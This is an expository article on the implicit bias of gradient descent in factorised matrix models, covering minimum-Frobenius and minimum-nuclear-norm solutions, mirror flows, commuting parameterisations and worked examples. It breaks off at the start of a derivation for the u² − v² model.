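# Implicit bias of gradient descent on factorised matrices: when it favours low nuclear norm and when low Frobenius norm

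## The problem: many matrices fit the data, and the choice of parameters decides which one is found

Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favours them. It matters because modern machine learning models usually have far more parameters than data points. Many settings of those parameters bring the training error to zero, but their predictions on new data can differ widely. The solution that training reaches depends on the algorithm, the starting point, and how the parameters combine to produce the model's output.

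Much of the theory concerns matrices, because matrix problems are simple enough for proofs and still show the effect. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. When the parameters are the entries of a matrix X and start at zero, it finds the fitting matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of the list of entries. When the parameters are two factors whose product is X, and the factors start small, it tends to find a fitting matrix of much lower nuclear norm, and often of low rank. Such products also occur in practice, for example in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, where pairs of trained matrices multiply each other directly (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024, *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*).

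Ideally, a theory would supply a function R such that training always ends at the solution that minimises R among those that fit the data. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe finding such a function as the hope behind the field, but they do not expect one to exist for every model. One does exist for gradient descent on the entries of X, and the proof takes a few lines.

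### Fewer measurements than entries

Let X be an unknown n × p matrix, and suppose the data consist of k linear measurements ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = yᵢ. Here each Aᵢ is a known matrix of the same shape as X, and ⟨A, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Recovering X from such data is matrix sensing. In the special case of matrix completion each Aᵢ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that each measurement reveals one entry, as when a film service knows some of its users' ratings and wants the rest. The usual loss is

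L(X) = ½ Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ − yᵢ)².

If k is smaller than np, the problem is underdetermined: there are nonzero matrices Z with ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩ = 0 for every i, and adding any multiple of such a Z to a solution gives another solution. All of these solutions have zero loss, so we can't use the loss to choose between them. In matrix completion, for example, a matrix that matches the known ratings and has a million in every other position fits the data perfectly.

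Recovery is still possible when the true matrix has some simple structure, and the main one of interest here is low rank. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition X = PΣQᵀ, where P and Q have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, called the singular values. (They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ.) The rank of X is the number of nonzero singular values. A 20 × 20 matrix has 400 entries, but Chou and colleagues calculate that one of rank 2 has only 76 degrees of freedom. Far fewer than 400 measurements might therefore be enough to determine it if training favoured low rank.

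Both norms are functions of the singular values. The Frobenius norm ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals √(Σσᵢ²). The nuclear norm is the plain sum Σσᵢ. For a positive semidefinite matrix (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue) the singular values are the eigenvalues, and the nuclear norm is simply the trace. The two norms satisfy

‖X‖_F ≤ ‖X‖_* ≤ √rank(X) · ‖X‖_F.

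The left inequality holds because the square of the sum of the singular values equals the sum of the σᵢ² plus cross terms that are never negative. The right inequality follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the nonzero singular values and a list of ones.

These inequalities explain why a small nuclear norm goes with low rank. Among matrices of Frobenius norm 1, those of rank one have nuclear norm 1, the least possible, while a matrix of rank r with equal nonzero singular values has nuclear norm √r. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) gives a sharper statement: on the set of matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds the rank. The nuclear norm is a workable substitute for the rank because minimising it under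 linear constraints is a convex problem, whereas minimising the rank under such constraints is NP-hard in general.

A matrix of minimum nuclear norm need not have minimum rank. Recht and colleagues prove that it does if, roughly, the measurements nearly preserve the Frobenius norm of every low-rank matrix. Suitable random measurements meet this condition with high probability once their number reaches the order of r(n + p) log(np) for a matrix of rank r. So even if training finds the matrix of minimum nuclear norm, it may not be the matrix someone wanted.

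### A running example

The smallest useful case has one measurement and two unknowns:

x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.

We can write the vector x = (x₁, x₂) as the diagonal matrix X = diag(x₁, x₂), with measurement matrix A = diag(1, 2). The singular values of X are |x₁| and |x₂|, so its Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of x and its nuclear norm is the ℓ1 norm |x₁| + |x₂|.

The point of the line closest to the origin is a multiple of (1, 2), and the constraint fixes the multiple at 0.4. The minimum-Frobenius solution is therefore (0.4, 0.8), with Frobenius norm about 0.894, nuclear norm 1.2 and rank 2. The minimum-nuclear-norm solution is (0, 1), for which both norms equal 1 and the rank is 1. To check that nothing on the line does better, halve the constraint:

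1 = ½x₁ + x₂ ≤ ½|x₁| + |x₂| ≤ |x₁| + |x₂|,

and the last step is an equality only when x₁ = 0. Off-diagonal entries would not change either answer. The point (2, 0) also fits and also has rank 1, but its nuclear norm is 2. Low rank alone would leave a tie here, and the nuclear norm breaks it in favour of the coordinate that the measurement weights more heavily.

### Descent on the entries of X

The gradient of L with respect to X is

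∇L(X) = Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ − yᵢ) Aᵢ,

which is always a combination of the measurement matrices. If descent starts at X = 0, every later iterate is a sum of such gradients and so has the form Σᵢ cᵢAᵢ. Suppose the process converges to a matrix X̂ that fits the data, and let Y be any other matrix that fits. Then ⟨Aᵢ, Y − X̂⟩ = 0 for every i. Since X̂ is itself a combination of the Aᵢ, it follows that ⟨X̂, Y − X̂⟩ = 0, and Pythagoras gives

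‖Y‖_F² = ‖X̂‖_F² + ‖Y − X̂‖_F².

X̂ has the smallest Frobenius norm of all the solutions. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) introduce their study of factorised training with this argument in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*. They also note that momentum and conjugate-gradient methods reach the same point, because they too only add up gradients.

The argument assumes convergence, which is not a serious gap for this loss. Chou and colleagues solve the equation of gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and prove that it converges from any starting point to the solution nearest that point in Euclidean distance. For finite steps, *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) gives sufficient conditions: a constant step size below 1/(2σ₁²), where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the map from X to its measurements,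 and a starting point that is a combination of the measurement matrices.

In the running example, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2) at every x, so gradient descent from the origin moves along the line through (1, 2) and stops at (0.4, 0.8).

In matrix completion, each measurement matrix has one nonzero entry, so a combination of them is zero wherever no measurement was taken. Gradient descent on the entries therefore reproduces the known ratings and predicts zero for all the others, whatever the known ratings are.

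### Descent on the factors

Suppose we write X = UUᵀ, where U is an n × n matrix, and run gradient descent on U. Every positive semidefinite X can be factorised this way (U can be its matrix square root), so the only restriction on X is that it be positive semidefinite. With two factors, X = UVᵀ, there is no restriction if the factors are large enough. For example, a square X can be factorised with U = X and V = I. The set of available solutions is then the same as before, so any change in the solution found must come from the path gradient descent takes.

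To find that route for UUᵀ, write G for ∇L(X), taken to be symmetric, as it is when the measurement matrices are symmetric. A small change dU in the factor changes X by dU·Uᵀ + U·dUᵀ, and so changes the loss by 2⟨GU, dU⟩. The gradient with respect to U is therefore 2GU, and gradient flow on U is dU/dt = −2GU. The product rule then gives

dX/dt = (dU/dt)Uᵀ + U(dU/dt)ᵀ = −2(∇L·X + X·∇L).

Gunasekar and colleagues write the same equation without its constant factor, which changes the speed of the flow but not its path. For comparison, gradient flow on the entries of X is dX/dt = −∇L.

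The factorised flow depends on where X is as well as on the gradient. In a basis of eigenvectors of X, with eigenvalues λᵢ, the (i, j) entry of dX/dt is −2(λᵢ + λⱼ)Gᵢⱼ. Directions in which X is already large respond strongly to the gradient, and directions in which it is tiny hardly respond. At X = 0 there is no movement at all, so factorised training cannot start from exactly zero and has to begin at some small nonzero matrix. (In favourable cases a change of variables absorbs this dependence on position and turns the equation into a mirror flow, in which the gradient of a convex potential at X moves along −∇L.)

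The running example shows how large the difference can be. For diagonal matrices, the equation reduces to dxᵢ/dt = −4gᵢxᵢ, where gᵢ is the i-th component of the gradient. At the point (0.1, 0.5), the measurement is 1.1 instead of 2, so the gradient is (−0.9, −1.8). Flow on the entries has velocity (0.9, 1.8), a ratio of 1 to 2. Flow on the factors has velocity (0.36, 3.6), a ratio of 1 to 10. The second coordinate is already larger, and flow on the factors widens the gap, which is at least the right direction for ending near (0, 1).

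With two separate factors the same calculation gives

dX/dt = −(∇L·VVᵀ + UUᵀ·∇L),

and here knowing X is no longer enough. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, stress this contrast between the symmetric and the asymmetric model. For single numbers x = uv, the speed is −g(u² + v²), where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to x. The value x = 1 moves at −2g if u = v = 1, and about fifty times faster if u = 10 and v = 0.1.

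On real data the change of parameters has a large effect. Gunasekar and colleagues trained on MovieLens 100k, a set of about 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, and fitted the training ratings almost exactly. The smallest nuclear norm that fits is 8,391. Descent on full-size factors U and V from a very small start reached 8,876, about 6 per cent above that minimum, while descent directly on the matrix entries ended at 20,912. The error on held-out ratings was 0.263 for the factorised solution and 1.000 for the direct one. These results come from one dataset and one choice of start and step size. The 6 per cent gap could come from the finite start, from the finite steps, or from the flow not actually minimising the nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that the gap closes in the limit of small starts and small steps, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes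 this conjecture as false in full generality.

### The nuclear norm as a sum of squares

There is an identity that seems to explain all of this at once. For any X,

‖X‖_* = min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all factorisations X = UVᵀ,

where ‖U‖ and ‖V‖ are Frobenius norms and the factors have at least rank(X) columns. To prove it, take the singular value decomposition X = PΣQᵀ. The nuclear norm is the trace of Σ = PᵀXQ = (PᵀU)(VᵀQ), and by Cauchy–Schwarz this trace is at most ‖PᵀU‖ · ‖VᵀQ‖. Multiplying by Pᵀ or Q cannot lengthen a factor, because their columns are orthonormal, so the nuclear norm is at most ‖U‖ · ‖V‖, which is at most ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²). The choice U = PΣ^½, V = QΣ^½ turns every step into an equality. Kobayashi and colleagues, who give this short proof of the bound, show that equality holds whenever UᵀU = VᵀV. In the symmetric case no minimum is needed: ‖U‖² is the trace of UUᵀ, which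 is the nuclear norm of X for every U.

The identity fully explains the effect of adding a penalty on the squared size of the factors to the loss. At the optimum, that penalty is a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. *Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization* (Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola) uses this equivalence in a method for predicting ratings, which limits the norm of the factors instead of their number of columns.

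The explanation for training with a penalty does not extend to training without one, because the loss itself does not favour small factors over larger ones that fit equally well. In the running example, suppose U starts at diag(√0.4, √0.8). The product is (0.4, 0.8) and the loss and gradient are both zero, so descent never moves U, although ‖U‖² is 1.2 and the fitting factor diag(0, 1) would reduce it to 1. With a penalty, U would move. We also cannot use the Pythagoras argument, which worked for the entries, to show that descent from near zero stops at the fitting factors nearest zero, which have the smallest nuclear norm. The fitting factors form a curved set, and the gradients no longer stay in one fixed subspace.

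Woodworth and colleagues tested the idea that gradient flow finds the fitting parameters nearest its starting point. They used a vector model that they could solve exactly, x = u² − v², with every coordinate of u and v starting at α. They computed the function that gradient flow minimises and the function it would minimise if the idea were correct. The two functions agree in the limits of very small and very large α but differ in between. This matters in practice because, if the idea were correct, the bias would approach the ℓ1 norm at a polynomial rate as α shrinks, whereas the true bias can require an exponentially small α to get equally close.

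## How a change of parameters becomes a mirror flow

Distance between parameters does not predict which solution training finds, so the theory follows X itself and asks how the choice of parameters alters its motion. Let X = G(θ), where θ holds all D trainable parameters and G is a smooth map. (The letter G now stands for this map, not for the gradient of the loss.) Treat X as a list of d numbers, and let J be the Jacobian of G, the d × D matrix whose entry in row i and column k is the derivative of Xᵢ with respect to θₖ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is Jᵀ∇L(X), so gradient flow on θ is dθ/dt = −Jᵀ∇L(X). Since dX/dt = J dθ/dt, we get

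dX/dt = −J Jᵀ ∇L(X).

The change of parameters affects the motion of X only through the d × d matrix JJᵀ. If the parameters are the entries of X, JJᵀ is the identity and we have ordinary gradient flow. If xᵢ = uᵢ², then J is diagonal with entries 2uᵢ, and JJᵀ = 4 diag(x). This gives dxᵢ/dt = −4gᵢxᵢ, the running example's equation for factorised diagonal matrices.

JJᵀ can be read as defining a metric, a rule for measuring small steps that varies from place to place. Moving X by a small amount dX requires a parameter change dθ with J dθ = dX. If JJᵀ is invertible, the shortest such dθ has squared length dXᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹dX, so the same step in X needs a smaller parameter change where JJᵀ is larger. Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, describe the general class of such flows, called Riemannian gradient flows. With H = (JJᵀ)⁻¹, the flow's step dX at each instant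 minimises ⟨∇L, dX⟩dt + ½dXᵀH dX, which balances the fall in the loss against the squared length of the step.

### Mirror flows and their potentials

A mirror flow is a Riemannian gradient flow whose metric comes from a single convex function R, called the potential. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, require R to be a Legendre function. This means that R is differentiable and strictly convex inside its domain (the region where it is finite), and that the length of ∇R(X) goes to infinity as X approaches the boundary of that domain. The mirror flow with potential R is

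d/dt ∇R(X) = −∇L(X).

Here ∇R(X) moves in the direction of −∇L(X). Since R is strictly convex, no two points X share the same ∇R(X), so its motion determines that of X. The boundary condition keeps X inside the domain, because ∇R(X) would have to become infinite for X to reach the boundary, and it cannot do so in finite time while ∇L stays bounded.

By the chain rule, the left side of the equation is ∇²R(X) dX/dt, where ∇²R is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A mirror flow is therefore the same thing as

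dX/dt = −(∇²R(X))⁻¹ ∇L(X).

Comparing this with the equation for dX/dt above shows that gradient flow on θ makes X follow a mirror flow if JJᵀ = (∇²R(X))⁻¹ along the whole path, for one fixed R.

Every potential comes with its own measure of how far apart two points are, the Bregman divergence:

D_R(X, Y) = R(X) − R(Y) − ⟨∇R(Y), X − Y⟩.

The Bregman divergence is the height of R at X above the tangent plane to R at Y. It is positive unless X = Y because R is strictly convex, but it is not symmetric in general. For R(X) = ½‖X‖_F², the Hessian is the identity, so the mirror flow is ordinary gradient flow, and the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance.

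The parameterisation xᵢ = uᵢ², with every uᵢ positive, gives the simplest potential that is not Euclidean. Since JJᵀ = 4 diag(x), we need a function R whose Hessian is diagonal with entries 1/(4xᵢ). Integrating once gives ∂R/∂xᵢ = ¼ ln xᵢ, and integrating again gives

R(x) = ¼ Σᵢ (xᵢ ln xᵢ − xᵢ).

The constants of integration would add only a linear function, which changes neither the Hessian nor the divergence. This is the entropy potential, so called because −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ is the entropy when the xᵢ are probabilities. Li and colleagues drop the factor ¼ in their introduction, which changes the speed of the flow but not its path. The domain is the set of vectors with no negative coordinate, and the slope ¼ ln xᵢ goes to −∞ as xᵢ approaches zero, so R is a Legendre function. The corresponding divergence is

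D_R(x, y) = ¼ Σᵢ (xᵢ ln(xᵢ/yᵢ) − xᵢ + yᵢ).

### What a mirror flow minimises

The reason for wanting a mirror flow is that we can then say exactly where training ends. Suppose a mirror flow with potential R starts at X₀, and assume the following:

- The model is linear: the loss depends on X only through the measurements ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩.
- The flow converges to a point X̂ inside the domain of R.
- X̂ fits the data exactly: ⟨Aᵢ, X̂⟩ = yᵢ for every i.

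Then X̂ has the smallest divergence D_R(X, X₀) from the starting point among all X that fit the data.

To prove this, consider the problem of minimising D_R(X, X₀) subject to the constraints ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = yᵢ. The gradient of D_R(X, X₀) with respect to X is ∇R(X) − ∇R(X₀). The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints, therefore require numbers λᵢ such that

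∇R(X) − ∇R(X₀) = Σᵢ λᵢAᵢ and ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = yᵢ for every i.

X̂ satisfies the constraints by assumption. For the other condition, recall that in a linear model the gradient of the loss is always a combination Σᵢ rᵢAᵢ of the measurement matrices. Integrating the mirror flow from time 0 to time T gives

∇R(X(T)) − ∇R(X₀) = −Σᵢ (∫₀ᵀ rᵢ dt) Aᵢ.

For every T, the right side is a combination of the Aᵢ. The set of such combinations is closed, so the limit ∇R(X̂) − ∇R(X₀) is also such a combination, and X̂ satisfies the KKT conditions.

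These conditions are enough because the problem is convex, and we can also check it directly. Let Y be any matrix that fits the data. Writing out the three divergences from the definition gives

D_R(Y, X₀) = D_R(Y, X̂) + D_R(X̂, X₀) + ⟨∇R(X̂) − ∇R(X₀), Y − X̂⟩.

The last term is zero because ∇R(X̂) − ∇R(X₀) is a combination of the Aᵢ and ⟨Aᵢ, Y − X̂⟩ = 0 for every i. So D_R(Y, X₀) exceeds D_R(X̂, X₀) by D_R(Y, X̂), which is positive unless Y = X̂. When R = ½‖X‖_F² and X₀ = 0, this is the Pythagoras argument for gradient descent on the matrix entries.

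The argument needs all three premises. If X entered the model nonlinearly, the gradients would not stay in one fixed span. An exact fit may also be impossible. For example, x = u² can never satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ = −2, so the flow shrinks x towards zero instead. Many earlier papers assumed convergence. Li and colleagues prove it for convex losses with a locally Lipschitz gradient and a minimiser in the domain, provided that R meets the mild regularity conditions of what they call a Bregman function.

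In the running example, x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, take x = u² and start at u = (0.1, 0.1), so that x₀ = (0.01, 0.01). The KKT conditions are

¼ ln(x₁/0.01) = λ and ¼ ln(x₂/0.01) = 2λ.

Eliminating λ gives x₂ = 100x₁², which combines with the constraint to give x ≈ (0.098, 0.951). The divergence of x from the start is about 0.882, compared with 0.906 for the minimum-nuclear-norm solution (0, 1) and 0.950 for the minimum-Frobenius solution (0.4, 0.8). The nuclear norm of x is about 1.049, close to the minimum of 1.

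We can see from the formula why it comes so close. If every coordinate of u starts at α, the divergence from the start is

¼ Σᵢ (xᵢ ln xᵢ − xᵢ + α²) + ½ ln(1/α) Σᵢ xᵢ.

The last sum is the nuclear norm of diag(x). Its weight grows only logarithmically as α shrinks, so α has to be very small before this term dominates.

### When the potential exists

For a general parameterisation there may be no suitable R. One possible obstacle is that two settings of θ can give the same X but different matrices JJᵀ, as happens for x = uv. Sometimes a conserved quantity removes this obstacle. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, work out an example that includes this one. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² fixed at its starting value λ, so

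JJᵀ = u² + v² = √(λ² + 4x²),

which depends only on x and the starting point. A single number x always has a potential, because we can integrate 1/√(λ² + 4x²) twice. Different values of λ give different potentials.

In higher dimensions there is a further obstacle: JJᵀ may be a function of X without its inverse being a Hessian. Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro give the test. A metric H(x) is the Hessian of some function if and only if

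∂Hᵢⱼ/∂xₖ = ∂Hᵢₖ/∂xⱼ for all i, j and k,

because third derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. Even the simple metric H = I + xxᵀ fails. Its entry H₁₂ = x₁x₂ has derivative x₂ with respect to x₁, whereas H₁₁ = 1 + x₁² does not depend on x₂ at all.

The same thing happens for a linear network with one hidden layer and a single output, where x = Ww for a matrix W and a vector w. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, analyse this case for starts with WᵀW = wwᵀ, a relation that gradient flow preserves. Writing r for the length of x, they derive

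JJᵀ = rI + xxᵀ/r.

So x responds to the gradient with strength 2r along its own direction and r perpendicular to it. A potential that depends only on r must have slope 1 everywhere to match the perpendicular response, but then its curvature along x is zero instead of the required 1/(2r). Vega and colleagues show that no other potential works either.

Vega and colleagues then use an observation from earlier work that JJᵀ becomes the inverse of the Hessian of ⅔‖x‖^(3/2) when divided by √r. The flow therefore follows the path of a mirror flow, but at a speed that depends on position. The KKT argument still holds, because the changing speed only multiplies the gradients by positive numbers, which keeps them in the same span. They also prove that the flow converges if the initial loss is below the loss at x = 0. As the starting x shrinks to zero, the limit of the flow approaches the solution of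 smallest Euclidean norm. This is consistent with a preference for low nuclear norm, because a vector seen as a one-column matrix has a single singular value, so its nuclear and Frobenius norms are equal.

### Commuting parameterisations

Li and colleagues found a condition on G that removes both obstacles at once. Each coordinate Gᵢ of the map has a gradient ∇Gᵢ in the space of parameters, and we can flow along that gradient as if Gᵢ were something to increase. The Lie bracket of two such gradients is

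[∇Gᵢ, ∇Gⱼ](θ) = ∇²Gⱼ(θ)∇Gᵢ(θ) − ∇²Gᵢ(θ)∇Gⱼ(θ).

The parameterisation is commuting if the Lie bracket of ∇Gᵢ and ∇Gⱼ is zero for every pair i, j at every θ. Flowing along ∇Gᵢ for a time s and then along ∇Gⱼ for a time t then leads to the same point as flowing in the reverse order, provided that both routes exist.

The order of these movements can matter for training because gradient flow on θ combines them. At each instant, it moves along every ∇Gᵢ at a rate of −∂L/∂Xᵢ. If the movements commute, the final position depends only on the total movement along each gradient, not on the order, which varies from one loss to another.

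Commuting is easy to check in two common cases. If each Gᵢ uses its own separate set of parameters, as with xᵢ = uᵢ² or xᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², both terms of the bracket are zero. Li and colleagues call such parameterisations separable. If each coordinate is a quadratic form Gᵢ(θ) = ½θᵀAᵢθ with Aᵢ symmetric, then ∇Gᵢ = Aᵢθ and the bracket is (AⱼAᵢ − AᵢAⱼ)θ. In that case the parameterisation commutes if and only if the matrices Aᵢ do. (These Aᵢ describe the parameterisation and are not the measurement matrices.)

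In matrix factorisation, the gradient flows of different matrix entries do not commute in general. For example, if X = UUᵀ and U is a single column (a, b), then X₁₁ = a² and X₁₂ = ab. Flowing along the gradient of X₁₁ scales a and leaves b unchanged. Flowing along the gradient of X₁₂ for a time t takes (1, 0) to (cosh t, sinh t). If we start at (1, 0), scale a by 2 and then follow the second flow, we reach (2 cosh t, 2 sinh t). In the opposite order, we reach (2 cosh t, sinh t). Li and colleagues use this failure to commute to rule out a mirror flow for general matrix factorisation.

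### From commuting to a potential

In their main theorem, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow with a commuting parameterisation is a mirror flow, and their proof constructs R. They assume that G is regular, meaning that J has rank d everywhere, and that whenever the flows along two coordinate gradients exist in one order, they also exist in the other.

Start from θ₀ and let ψ(μ) be the point reached by flowing along ∇G₁ for a time μ₁, then along ∇G₂ for a time μ₂, and so on, going backwards where μᵢ is negative. Because the order does not matter, we can treat any one of these movements as the last, so ∂ψ/∂μᵢ = ∇Gᵢ(ψ) for every i. Now let μ(t) be the accumulated negative gradient of the loss during training,

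μ(t) = −∫₀ᵗ ∇L(X(s)) ds.

By the chain rule, ψ(μ(t)) has velocity Jᵀ dμ/dt = −Jᵀ∇L(X). It also starts at θ₀, so it equals the training path θ(t).

The next step is to view X as a function of μ, namely X = G(ψ(μ)). The Jacobian of this function is JJᵀ, which is symmetric. A function with a symmetric Jacobian (on a region without holes) is the gradient of some scalar function Q, so X = ∇Q(μ). The Hessian of Q is JJᵀ, which is positive definite because G is regular, so Q is strictly convex. The potential R is the convex conjugate of Q:

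R(X) = sup_μ (⟨μ, X⟩ − Q(μ)).

∇R is the inverse of ∇Q by a standard property of conjugates, so ∇R(X(t)) = μ(t). Differentiating gives d/dt ∇R(X) = −∇L(X), which is the equation of a mirror flow.

The construction uses G and θ₀ but not the loss. The loss only determines the path μ(t) takes, and so which reachable points training visits. The same R therefore works for every dataset and every loss, even if the loss changes during training. R does depend on the starting parameters, so two θ₀ with the same X₀ can have different potentials, as happens for x = uv with different values of λ.

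At t = 0 nothing has accumulated, so ∇R(X₀) = μ(0) = 0 and the starting point X₀ is the minimum of R. The divergence D_R(X, X₀) is then R(X) minus a constant, so under the three premises above, training finds the solution that minimises R.

For commuting quadratic forms we can write everything down. Flowing along ∇Gᵢ means solving dθ/dμᵢ = Aᵢθ, so the solution is a matrix exponential:

ψ(μ) = exp(Σᵢ μᵢAᵢ)θ₀ and Q(μ) = ¼‖exp(Σᵢ μᵢAᵢ)θ₀‖².

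Differentiating the formula for Q with respect to μⱼ confirms it, since the result is ½ψᵀAⱼψ, which equals Gⱼ(ψ). Li and colleagues require the vectors Aᵢθ₀ to be linearly independent. Under this condition and the same assumptions on the loss as before, they also prove convergence. The condition rules out, for example, starting a coordinate of x = u² at exactly zero, where it would never move.

Applied to x = u² with every uᵢ starting at α, the recipe gives Q(μ) = ¼ Σᵢ α² exp(4μᵢ). Then xᵢ = α² exp(4μᵢ), so μᵢ = ¼ ln(xᵢ/α²), and the conjugate is

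R(x) = ¼ Σᵢ (xᵢ ln(xᵢ/α²) − xᵢ).

This is the entropy potential again, now with a linear term determined by the starting point. Applying the same method to x = u² − v² gives the hyperbolic entropy, which also allows negative coordinates.

### The converse, and what remains open

Conversely, Li and colleagues prove that every mirror flow defined by a smooth Legendre function R arises from some parameterisation. The Hessian of R defines a metric on the domain of R, and Nash's embedding theorem gives a length-preserving map F from this domain into a Euclidean space of high enough dimension. Preserving lengths means that JᵀJ = ∇²R, where J is the Jacobian of F. Taking G to be the inverse of F gives a parameterisation whose gradient flow reproduces the mirror flow.

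In one dimension the construction can be easy. For R″ = 1/(4x), F′ = √R″ = 1/(2√x), so F(x) = √x and the inverse is x = u². In general, the theorem guarantees that G exists but does not provide a practical way to find it. Finding G can be difficult even in one dimension. Ghai, Lu and Hazan (2022), in *Non-convex online learning via algorithmic equivalence*, point out that for the hyperbolic entropy F is the integral of (x² + β²)^(−1/4), which has no known closed form. The parametrisation x = u² − v², which uses two parameters per coordinate instead of one, gives the mirror flow for this entropy.

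Commuting is sufficient for a mirror flow, but Li and colleagues prove only a weaker condition necessary. Suppose that from every starting point some R describes the flow for every loss, including losses that change over time. A changing loss can then push the parameters briefly along ∇Gᵢ, then along ∇Gⱼ, then back along ∇Gᵢ and ∇Gⱼ in turn. The pushes cancel, so ∇R(X) returns to its starting value, and X must return as well. But the parameters generally end up displaced in the direction of the Lie bracket. For X to be unchanged, J must send the bracket to zero, and the same reasoning applies to brackets of brackets. The necessary condition therefore allows nonzero brackets, provided that moving along them does not change X.

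Li and colleagues conjecture that this weaker condition is also sufficient. The conjecture is plausible because, if no bracket of any order changes X, one can show that moving along a bracket does not change JJᵀ either. The hidden displacement in θ then has no effect on how X moves next. The condition already excludes some parameterisations. *Implicit Regularization for Group Sparsity* (2023) studies models in which several coordinates xᵢ = u²vᵢ share the same u. It calculates the brackets, finds that they change x, and concludes that from some starting points no Legendre function can describe the flow.

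The conjecture still appears to be open. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025), which studies explicit regularisation, and *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) both still rely on commuting as the known sufficient condition. Marcotte and colleagues, who regard commuting as rare in practice, find weaker conditions, but these guarantee only that X follows some Riemannian gradient flow, whereas the KKT argument needs a potential. Vega and colleagues avoid the problem for particular models by letting the speed vary.

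Li and colleagues also asked whether a smooth, regular, commuting parameterisation on an open set has to be separable, if we allow a linear change of coordinates in X. Their converse theorem produces non-separable examples, but those commute only on a d-dimensional surface within the parameter space. As they word the question, a small quadratic example answers it. Take three positive parameters and let

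x₁ = θ₁² + θ₃² and x₂ = θ₂² + θ₃².

Both quadratic forms have diagonal matrices, so they commute, and J has rank 2 everywhere. If this parameterisation were separable after a linear change of coordinates B, JJᵀ would have the form BΔBᵀ, with Δ diagonal and B fixed, and such matrices span at most two dimensions. Here JJᵀ has diagonal entries 4(θ₁² + θ₃²) and 4(θ₂² + θ₃²) and off-diagonal entry 4θ₃². As θ varies, these matrices span the three-dimensional space of symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so the parameterisation is commuting but not separable.

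### Finite steps, and choosing the potential directly

Everything so far concerns infinitely small steps. With a finite step size η, the natural counterpart of mirror flow is mirror descent:

∇R(Xₖ₊₁) = ∇R(Xₖ) − η∇L(Xₖ).

Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro show that this is what we get if we hold the gradient of the loss fixed during each step but let the metric keep changing with X. Holding both fixed gives a different algorithm, natural gradient descent. Gradient descent on the parameters is different again. For x = u², a step multiplies u by 1 − 2ηg, where g is the gradient with respect to x. The three methods therefore multiply x by

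- exp(−4ηg) for mirror descent,
- 1 − 4ηg for natural gradient descent,
- (1 − 2ηg)² for gradient descent on u.

At ηg = 0.1 these factors are about 0.670, 0.600 and 0.640. They agree to first order in η, so the differences between them disappear in the limit of small steps.

The KKT argument still holds exactly for mirror descent, because the steps change ∇R(x) by a sum of multiples of the Aᵢ, just as the integral did. It holds only approximately for gradient descent on u, because each step changes ln x by 2 ln(1 − 2ηg), which is not proportional to g. The total change in ∇R(x) can therefore leave the span of the Aᵢ.

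Ghai and colleagues show that one step of mirror descent and one step of gradient descent on the parameters, starting from the same point, end at most order η^(3/2) apart if G is one-to-one and R and G are sufficiently smooth. They use this to show that in online learning, where a new loss arrives each round, gradient descent on the parameters has a regret of order T^(2/3) after T rounds. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed choice. The entropy potential is not smooth enough near zero, so in that case they keep every coordinate above a small threshold. Their result concerns the size of the loss and does not identify the solution that gradient descent with finite steps finally reaches.

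To get a particular bias, we can also choose R ourselves and run mirror descent directly on X, without a factorisation. Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2026) do this in *Implicit Bias and Convergence of Matrix Stochastic Mirror Descent*, computing gradients on random batches of the data. They prove that for a strongly convex potential and a small enough step, the method converges to the fitting matrix with the smallest divergence from the starting matrix. Their proof uses the same KKT conditions. To favour low rank, they choose R(X) = Σσᵢᵖ with p = 1.05, which is close to the nuclear norm but still differentiable. Their convergence theorem covers this choice once they add a small multiple of ‖X‖_F², but in general it gives no rate.

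They tested the method on completing 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5, with between 10 and 90 per cent of the entries known. After 200 iterations it had a lower error than two standard methods based on shrinking singular values, and the advantage was largest when few entries were known. Every method ran for the same number of iterations, so the experiment does not show whether this one reaches a better final solution or only converges faster.

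## How the starting scale moves the bias between the two norms

For x = u² − v², with the squares taken coordinate by coordinate, we can solve gradient flow exactly and see how the starting scale changes the solution. Suppose every coordinate of u and v starts at α. Then x starts at zero for every α, so α affects the result only by changing how x responds to the gradient. Unlike x = u², this parameterisation lets x start at zero without the parameters getting stuck. As before, the Frobenius and nuclear norms of diag(x) are ‖x‖₂ and ‖x‖₁.

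### Solving the flow

Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule,

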